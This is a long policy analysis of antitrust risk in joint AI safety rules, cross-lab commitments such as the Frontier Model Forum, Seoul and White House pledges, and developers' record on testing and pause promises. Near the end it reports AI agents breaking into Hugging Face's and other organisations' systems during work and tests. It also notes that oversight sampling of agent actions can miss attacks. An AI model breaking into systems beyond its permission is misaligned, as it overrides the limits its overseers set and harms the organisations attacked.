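So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the subscribers opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision keeps SpaceXAI in the case but does not settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether one would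 have been illegal.

### Five forum rules ranked by legal risk

Suppose five developers, which together sell most of the advanced AI services in the United States and Europe, set up a forum and consider five rules. The table ranks the rules from safest to riskiest under competition law. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, since no court has ruled on any of these rules for AI.

| Rule | Likely American treatment | Likely European treatment | What would increase the risk |
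|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Members share reports of vulnerabilities | Rule of reason, with little to object to | Usually lawful | Reports that reveal launch dates or business plans |
| 2. Members write a common test method that anyone may use | Rule of reason | Usually lawful if the process is open | A method designed to make one rival's models fail |
| 3. Every member must run a minimum test before release | Rule of reason | Lawful if necessary and proportionate | High costs for small firms, or a pass mark that rivals control |
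| 4. Every member waits 14 days after testing before release | Possibly illegal per se | Possibly a restriction by object | Any sign that members wanted to protect sales of older models |
| 5. Members refuse to sell computing power or model access to non-members | Illegal per se if firms need these to compete | Probably a restriction by object | No fair way for an outsider to join |

Sharing vulnerability reports comes closest to what the 2014 policy on cyberattacks covers, and the Frontier Model Forum's members have already agreed to share such information. The forum can lower the risk further by having its own staff remove details of unreleased products before passing a report on. A report that a flaw affects "the model we launch on 3 May", for example, gives competitors valuable information that they do not need for fixing their own models.

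Like the standard AdBlue filler, a common test method leaves members free to decide how well their products will perform. The main danger is that some members could capture the process for choosing the method. After *Hydrolevel* and *Allied Tube*, a careful forum would let outside experts vote, publish the reasons for its choices and give developers with unusual designs a way to appeal.

Making the test compulsory limits members' freedom, but they can still compete by doing more than it requires. If the rule requires each member only to run the test and publish the score, each still decides for itself whether to release its model. But if the rule also sets a pass mark, the members are jointly deciding which models customers may buy, and the rule starts to resemble an agreement on output. Having an independent panel set the mark would reduce that risk but not remove it.

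The 14-day wait directly limits when customers can get a product. The forum's best argument would be that the wait is part of a wider testing programme and improves the products, and a court might then apply the rule of reason. That argument would be stronger if outside testers needed the 14 days. If nobody tested anything during the wait, it would be very hard to distinguish from the carmakers' alleged agreement to install equipment on a common date. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes developers who promise to slow down together from those who jointly fund safety research while each sets its own timetable.

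The refusal to deal comes last because it harms companies that never agreed to the forum's rules. The order of the last two rules could change depending on the details. If members refused outsiders only the forum's test software, and an outsider could write its own, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* suggests a court would apply the rule of reason. Computing power is different because a developer cannot train a model without it. Refusing to deal with a company as punishment for breaking the 14-day wait would combine the two riskiest rules.

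Some of the most effective enforcement in other industries avoided this problem because the enforcer decided alone. Google, for example, decided on its own to reject Symantec's website certificates. A cloud company could likewise require customers to pass a test, and an insurer could refuse cover to those that failed it, as long as neither agreed this with its competitors. Acting alone still carries some legal risk, because a dominant company can break other parts of competition law by itself.

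A developer could put the 14-day wait in its own safety framework, which California can enforce. Section 1 would not apply because it would have made no agreement with its rivals, but the developer would have no assurance that they would wait too.

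## What the founding texts of cross-lab AI bodies require

The texts that AI developers have signed together since 2023 mostly commit each company to testing, reporting on and overseeing its own models. Developers have so far avoided agreeing on release dates, and competition law would probably treat such an agreement harshly.

The Frontier Model Forum is the only standing body, though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Developers have also made joint promises to governments at the White House in July 2023 and September 2026, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in the Paris call for AI safety and security in November 2026. In the table, "not stated" means that the published text, or the fullest public account of it, contains no such term.

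| Text | Members or signatories | Verb | Deadline | Who checks | Penalty | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum: conditions of joining | Firms that develop or deploy frontier models | "must" | On joining | The Forum, from the firm's evidence | Not stated | Not stated |
| Frontier Model Forum: information-sharing agreement, March 2025 | The Forum's members | "facilitate" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
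| White House commitments, 2023 | 15 companies | "commit to", "work toward", "invest in" | None | The company and testers it chooses | None | Lapse when similar regulation takes effect |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies | "will"; in extreme cases "commit not to" | February 2025, for publishing a safety framework | The company | None | A company may change its approach if it explains why |
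| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | "are committed to" | None at first | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dates added to the accord, December 2026 | The same 6 | "agreed", "committed", "will aim" | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Board committee | Not stated | Not stated |
| Paris call, November 2026 | 10 companies and 6 states | "committed to", as reported | Not stated | Some independent testers | Unclear | Not stated |
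| Standards Authority (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic so far | No rules yet | Launch hoped for by early 2027 | Possibly auditors that it certifies | Undecided | Undecided |

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum's annual report lists a board of six people, one from each company. Most of them work on policy, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. By contrast, the board of INPO, the nuclear industry's institute, consisted mainly of chief executives, who could order their own companies to act. A policy director who accepts a rule at the Forum still has to persuade the colleagues who decide when a model goes on sale.

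To join the Forum, a firm must meet three conditions. It must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must demonstrate a track record on safety through documents, review processes and research. It must also have "clear intentions to contribute" to the Forum. The safety condition gives some protection against adverse selection, because a firm with no safety work to show should not get in. But the Forum assesses firms against these conditions when they apply, and the annual report does not describe any later check.

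The three conditions do not require a member to stay for a minimum period or to show that it can delay a model's deployment. Either requirement would give the Forum's rules more force. A company committed for three years could not resign the day before a launch. If somebody at the company had clear authority to stop a launch, it would at least be able to keep a release commitment, though it might still choose not to.

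The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If an engineer who can test frontier models costs $500,000 a year, $3 million would pay for six of them and leave nothing for computing power. By comparison, INPO sends about 20 people to inspect a single site.

The Forum publishes guidance and supports research but does not inspect its members. It manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023. A grant from the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions measure how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. Members can use the test, but nothing in the annual report requires them to.

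The Forum's guidance is also optional. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus among developers on when a model's biological abilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, show only to trusted experts or keep private. The Forum calls this classification "preliminary". A member that ignored both briefs would break no rule, just as a firm breaks none by declining to adopt an ISO standard.

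The closest thing to a shared duty is the agreement on sharing information that members signed in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes its three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model, such as a way of wording a request that gets past its safeguards.
- Threats are attempts to steal or tamper with models, and include information about who is behind them.
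- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons or acting without human control.

The Forum says the agreement is meant to "facilitate" sharing, which suggests that members have no duty to report. Its public description of the agreement sets no time limit for reporting and no consequence for failing to report. Members still have a reason to take part, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others, so a developer that warns its rivals can expect useful warnings in return. A developer has less reason to tell rivals about its own models' dangerous capabilities, since that may reveal how far ahead it is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing one another's capabilities can also make the teams less careful.

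These warnings are probably the most useful thing the Forum could withhold from a member, but withholding them would be a poor sanction, because a developer that no longer heard about new attacks would be slower to protect its models, and the public would bear part of the risk.

Neither the annual report nor the page on information sharing describes a power to order a test, stop a release or expel a member. The Forum's bylaws may well include a procedure for removing members, as non-profit bylaws often do. But the Forum does not present expulsion as a way to enforce its safety practices, which are only recommendations.

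### The 2023 White House commitments

The Frontier Model Forum was founded partly to keep an earlier promise. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. Four of the seven announced the Forum five days later. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, made similar commitments that September.

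The verbs vary in strength. The companies "commit to" internal and external red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its flaws. They only "work toward" sharing information with each other and with governments, and they "invest in" security to protect unreleased models from theft. The red-teaming commitment is the firmest of the three. But it doesn't specify how long the testing should last, who should do it or what should happen if the results are bad, so a company could claim to have kept it by hiring two experts for an afternoon.

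The promise to publish is easier to check. The companies promised to report on each significant new model's capabilities and limitations, and on the safety tests they had run. Anyone can see whether a report exists, but not whether it leaves out an embarrassing result.

It is also unclear which models the commitments now cover. Where they refer to particular models, they apply only to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", for which the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. If "current" means July 2023, these commitments cover almost every model that a leading developer now releases. If it means the day of release, they cover only models more powerful than any already available, and a developer releasing the second most powerful model would not have to apply them to it.

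The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. The text has no withdrawal procedure and no penalties, so a company would have little need to withdraw formally.

### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a Seoul summit hosted by Britain and South Korea in May 2024, are more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The signatories include Chinese developers such as Zhipu.

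Each company promised to assess its models' risks, including before deployment, and to set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate precautions. It also promised to explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if its precautions were not enough. The most explicit release commitment in any of these texts covers the extreme case, in which the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

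The promise's weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose two developers find that their models can guide a trained chemist, but not a beginner, through most of the steps of making a nerve agent. The one that set its threshold at helping trained chemists has to hold its model back until it finds an adequate safeguard. The less cautious developer, which set its threshold at helping beginners, can release its model at once and gain customers without breaking the promise.

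The company also judges whether its precautions are good enough. It may ask outsiders for advice and is supposed to give trusted bodies, such as its home government, details it cannot publish, but none of them can overrule its decision. Under the EU's code of practice, by contrast, the European Commission can reject a weak justification.

The Seoul commitments set only one fixed deadline, which was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. A company can later change its approach if it publishes the change and its reasons, so it can raise an inconvenient threshold without withdrawing from the commitments.

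### The Paris call

In November 2026, ten companies and the governments of Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere among the companies.

According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down their systems when things go wrong. The shutdown promise goes further than the Seoul commitments in that it applies to models customers are already using. How strongly it binds the companies depends on what counts as going wrong and who decides, because a developer that could wait until it was itself convinced of the danger would give up very little.

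The signatories also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. These standards do not yet exist, so the signatories can try to keep them lenient while writing them. Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. A further statement, the Dumfries House Principles, followed on 4 December 2026.

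### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". President Trump signed it with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which some reports call xAI or SpaceX. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers" that each company is to put in place:

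1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are meant to ensure that models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
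4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

News reports differ on how strong the obligation is. The Tribune's story uses the word "mandates", whereas Kumari, in *US AI accord*, writes that the document "asks" companies to take these steps. The document itself ends with a statement that the companies "are committed to doing this", which is a fairly plain promise but not a legal duty.

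The companies mostly promised to follow procedures. If a model breaks into another company's systems despite its developer's controls, the developer can reply that it had controls and will improve them. None of the four layers requires a developer to delay or withhold a model. The third and fourth could reveal a reason to do so, but the developer would still decide whether to act on it.

The auditor's task is also narrow, because the auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, a developer's control might be a weekly review of 1 per cent of its AI agents' actions. The auditor could confirm that staff review a properly chosen sample every week, even if the review would probably miss an attack that lasted two days. Outside certification of Responsible Care had a similar limit.

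Kumari notes that the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and presumably replace one whose findings it dislikes. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, still considers the accord a positive step in many ways. The accord gives someone outside management a defined role in every company, which the 2023 and 2024 commitments did not.

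The original text had no deadlines. On 3 December the government's AI task force met the six companies and set some. CNA carried a Reuters report of the White House's statement, which uses a different verb for different items:

- The companies "agreed" to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also agreed to announce, by the same day, a process for implementing internal controls.
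- They "committed" to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027.
- They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord.

The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) says that companies must hold the committee meeting, but the statement quoted by Reuters presents it only as an aim. A company whose committee had not met by February could therefore say that it had aimed to hold the meeting. The promise to hire an auditor is stricter, because a company without one on 31 December will have broken it.

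The companies could meet every deadline and still not have working controls. By the end of December they must announce a process for implementing controls and, according to The News International, draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity. By the end of January they must set minimum standards for the controls. No deadline has been reported for putting the controls into operation or for an auditor's first findings. The companies also have not settled exactly what the controls will monitor. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, draws on reporting by Semafor and notes that the "critical areas" in the December statement are not yet fully defined.

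The News International reports that the original accord does not make clear what would happen to a company that failed to comply. The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates federal policy on AI. It could embarrass a company by announcing that it had missed a deadline, and the Federal Trade Commission might step in if a company falsely claimed to have met one. Trump announced the force on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due about 1 February, the day after the companies' last deadline.

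The accord also says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. This looks like a weak threat of regulation, because the president has described the arrangement as corporate "self-policing" and presented that as its merit.

### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected it to need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and large-scale computing. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

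The three companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that they were now going ahead without the government and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The reported functions also differ from those Hassabis proposed. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists setting standards for pre-release tests and safety incident reporting, and certifying outside auditors. A body that did only this would not test models itself. It would be much cheaper to run than the one Hassabis described, but it would learn what happened inside a developer only from the auditors and the developer's own reports.

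The better-sourced reports on the Authority describe a working group, a tentative name and a search for a chief executive, and give no launch date. Some news aggregators, however, have described it as already launched.

The companies modeled the Authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokers, but under the current plan it would lack FINRA's legal powers. Stan reports that the Authority's enforcement powers "have not been set out".

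The Authority might have more power over auditors than over developers. If customers, insurers or the White House came to expect a certified auditor, an auditing firm that lost its certificate would lose clients. That risk would give the firm a reason to report findings that the developer paying for the audit didn't want reported. This would work only if the Authority was willing to withdraw a firm's certificate for being too lenient with one of the Authority's own funders.

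Certified auditors would also fill a gap in the White House accord, which requires each company to hire an auditor but sets no standard for one. However, the six signatories are due to hire their auditors by 31 December, possibly before the Authority exists. The Authority might later have to certify firms that already work for its founders or tell the founders to replace them.

It is also unclear who would join. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the accord but are not among the three companies reported to be planning the Authority. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, had accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He questioned who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests they protect, but did not object to rules as such. Cohere's later support for the Paris call is consistent with that position. The founders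 could answer part of his complaint by giving smaller developers votes on the standards, which would also lower the risk of an antitrust claim over a captured standard.

### Which companies have signed what

Only Anthropic and OpenAI are involved in all of these bodies and pledges. Google has not signed the Paris call. Microsoft and Amazon signed the earlier commitments to governments and have seats on the Frontier Model Forum's board, but did not sign the September accord. SpaceXAI signed in Seoul and at the White House in 2026 but has no seat on the Forum's board. Much of the growth in shared promises since 2023 has therefore added duties for companies that already had some, while several of their competitors have fewer.

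Uneven membership matters because members compete with non-members for the same customers. In the experiments by Kosfeld and colleagues, players were mostly unwilling to set up a sanctioning body unless everyone joined. Developers have signed texts that some rivals did not, possibly because breaking these texts has so few consequences. Developers may be harder to persuade if the Authority proposes real penalties.

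Nvidia is an unusual signatory to the accord because other developers depend on its chips. But the accord commits it only to the same four layers as the other signatories and gives it no role in enforcement.

### A shortened test under each text

Suppose a developer that normally tests each new model for fourteen days hears of a rival's launch and releases its own model after five. It would break none of the Forum's published rules, because the Forum only recommends practices. It would probably also comply with the 2023 commitments, which require red-teaming but don't specify how much.

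Under the Seoul commitments, whether a developer has cut its testing too short depends on what it wrote in its own safety framework. If the framework specified fourteen days of testing and the developer did less, it has broken the framework, and California could seek a penalty. If the framework mentioned only "appropriate testing", the developer has a good defence. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague, since a more precise framework exposes them to more criticism.

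The White House accord might at least leave a record of the breach. If the fourteen days were one of the developer's internal controls, the internal team should notice the shortfall and the auditor should find it later. Both report to the board committee, whose members have a duty to the company's shareholders. The committee might discipline the manager responsible or decide that the launch justified the breach. None of the four layers requires the company to tell the public or the other five signatories what the auditor found, so those signatories might never learn of the breach and could not respond to it.

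The Standards Authority could close that gap with two fairly modest rules. One would set a minimum test before release, and the other would require certified auditors to publish whether each developer had run it. Neither rule would need fines or legal powers, or reveal how capable an unreleased model was. A developer could still resign before the launch unless the founders also wrote a notice period into the membership contract.

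## Whether AI developers have kept shared testing and release commitments

A developer could cut a fourteen-day test to five days without leaving any public sign. The evidence on whether developers keep their commitments therefore comes mostly from what the companies publish, and from a few decisions too big to hide.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive check of the eight promises. It scores the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

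The research team split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the text. They searched what each company had itself published by 31 December 2024 for evidence on each indicator, and gave one point if the evidence was good enough and none otherwise. Two researchers scored all 480 combinations separately and agreed on 363 of them, or 76 per cent. The whole team settled the rest. The disagreements arose largely because the commitments are vague.

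Amazon's score for red-teaming shows how the rubric works. This commitment has three indicators:

- Internal red-teaming: 1 point, because Amazon wrote that its staff attack its models by hand.
- External red-teaming: 0 points, because the researchers found no evidence of it.
- Coverage of the risks listed in the commitment: 0 points, because nothing showed that Amazon had tested whether its models could copy themselves or what they might do with outside tools.

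Amazon scored one of three points, or 33 per cent, for red-teaming and 20 of 30, or 67 per cent, across all eight commitments.

| Signed | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
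| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The average for all 16 was 53 per cent. Scores varied even more between commitments than between the two main groups of signatories:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
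| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The paper reports two different averages for this commitment because Palantir gets no points in the text but full marks in the tables. The higher average is consistent with the paper's overall totals. Whichever score is right for Palantir, at least ten companies got no points.

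Anthropic's top score of 24 out of 30 includes all four points for marking sound and image models, although it makes none. Without that item, it would have 20 out of 26, or 77 per cent instead of 80.

### Silence and breach

A low score may only mean that a company disclosed too little. Adobe wrote that it red-teams its image generator but not which risks it looks for, so it got no point for internal red-teaming. Anthropic described its access controls but didn't say that they limited who could reach the model weights, so it got no point for limiting that access. Companies also have a good reason to withhold security details, which might help a thief.

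The commitment on public reporting was the only one in which the companies promised to publish evidence of what they did, so failing to publish it comes close to a breach. Every company described what its flagship model could do, which also helps to sell it. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published their safety evaluations. The companies kept the promise best where it suited them anyway, so their high score for describing capabilities is weak evidence that the promise bound them.

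A high score from Wang and colleagues does not prove that a company kept its commitments. They gave a point for a constructive step even if the company did other things that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers also ignored leaks and press reports, so a company that published a good policy and then broke it could keep its points.

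### Early signatories and Forum members

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent, against 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This is almost the same comparison as the one between early and late signatories, because the July 2023 group consists of those six companies and Inflection. Inflection signed early but did not join the Forum, and it scored 37 per cent. One company is too few to show whether it was early signing or Forum membership that mattered.

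Part of the gap comes from the scoring. Two of the 30 indicators cover sharing information with other companies and belonging to a body that shares information on risks, and a company could get both points by being in the Forum. Those two indicators explain at most 7 of the 34 percentage points. Most of the rest may reflect which companies joined. Forum members are large developers that had to show a record on safety to get in, whereas several of the other companies mainly use models built by others. Without scores from before 2023, nobody can tell whether joining the Forum or signing the commitments changed what a company did.

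### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments are easier to check, because signatories had until February 2025 to publish a safety framework.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit opened in May 2024. Naver, a South Korean company, and Magic, a small American developer, followed later that year. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then and replaced it in August. These companies and Nvidia make up the twelve, out of 20 signatories, that METR had counted by December 2025. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, gave the same total in early 2026.

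The cluster of publications in February 2025 suggests the deadline had some effect, but eight signatories were missing from METR's list ten months after it passed. One of them, the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had no published framework in June 2026.

This evidence has since become harder to interpret, because California and the European Union now require large developers to have such a framework. A company that publishes or improves one in 2026 may be obeying the law rather than keeping a promise.

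### The AI Safety Index

The latest independent grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. The evidence, gathered up to 3 June, came from public material and an optional company survey. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

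| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | F | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | F | D- | No |
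| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | F | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F | F | No |

The letter grades make some of the changes look larger than they were. OpenAI fell from C+ to C with a score of 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept it at C+.

The four companies that did not answer the survey ranked lowest. They may have lost marks by staying silent, as companies did in the White House study, or careless companies may be less willing to answer questions about safety.

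Mistral, a French developer, objected that the Index penalises companies that let customers download their models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to deploy a model and can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

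Mistral's objection is reasonable for safeguards that operate while people use a model, because a developer controls these only if it runs the model itself. The objection is weaker for tests before release, which matter more when the developer can't recall a model after people download it. Z.ai also offers downloadable models, and it ranked four places higher than Mistral.

Axios also noted that the institute has long pressed for tougher action against catastrophic risks and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A different panel might have given higher grades. The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed.

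Some of the panel's findings are less a matter of opinion. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisory group, that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and that xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. A promise to hold a model back means little if nobody at the company has clear authority to do so over the objections of its sales and product managers.

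### Decisions that cost something

A few decisions since 2025 are better evidence than any score of how far developers' promises bind them. The table lists who made each decision.

| Decision | Date | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report | March 2025 | Google |
| Dropping a pledge to pause without adequate safeguards | February 2026 | Anthropic |
| Blocking foreigners' access to Mythos | June 2026 | US government |
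| Pausing some training after the attack on Hugging Face | Summer 2026 | OpenAI |
| Delaying GPT-6 Astra, then limiting access to it | August and September 2026 | OpenAI, which told the White House |
| Pausing work on its most capable models | September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI |

### Google and the late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet. Google did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would report on significant new models, and Fortune (2025) described the omission as an apparent violation of that promise.

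The card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It was six pages long, and Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called its information on safety tests "meager". The card did not mention testing by outsiders, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. On 28 April Google added that outsiders had tested the model but did not name them. A longer report followed in late June.

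Google told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments, and that it would publish a detailed report with the final version of the model. Whether Google was late depends on what counts as a release. Its report came three weeks late if a model is released when the public can first use it. But if a release happens only when the developer stops calling the model experimental or a preview, the developer can put off its report for as long as it keeps that label.

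In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model. But Google itself said the institute got the model only after its release. Under the Seoul commitments, companies must assess risks before deployment but may do so themselves, and Google said it had run internal tests, so the institute's late access was not necessarily a breach. Google's defence therefore seems reasonable on testing but poor on reporting.

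Fortune (2025) found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. That argument may well be correct under the 2023 commitments, which cover only the most powerful models, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models counted.

Publishing a model card is a small burden compared with delaying a launch. If developers postpone model cards when they are in a hurry, a promise to delay a launch by two weeks is likely to need stronger support.

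### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first developer to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that omits this promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. It also said that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for more capable models. It cited a security standard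 designed to stop the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers "currently not possible".

Competition was another reason. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, it would lose its ability to do useful safety research and the world might be no safer. A company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise would say the same, but the argument follows directly from the theory of collective action, and Williams and Freund, who initially criticized the change, largely accept it.

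The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. A footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would have paused, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody would keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

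Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now also has to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same, but it can't easily see how well competitors' safeguards work.

It is debatable whether the revision broke the Seoul commitments. Anthropic explained its change of approach, as the commitments require. But a policy under which it might go ahead despite severe risks is hard to reconcile with the commitments' promise to hold a model back in the extreme case. No organization was responsible for deciding whether Anthropic had broken the commitments. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

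The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI nevertheless stopped work several times in the months that followed. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused some of its training for two weeks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company also stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI then checked each kind of work before resuming it. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

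OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it had "incurred great cost" from the interruption, and it expected the new safeguards to add an average of 20 per cent to the computing needed for parts of its training. Outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million.

OpenAI also delayed GPT-6 Astra, a new model not involved in the attack, because it could find and exploit security flaws. A White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed" the government of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). A spokesperson later said that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" (Fortune, 2026). When OpenAI released Astra in September, it at first gave the full cyber capabilities only to a small group that included the US government.

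Anthropic at first said in August that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. But on 31 August the company announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, after its own models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

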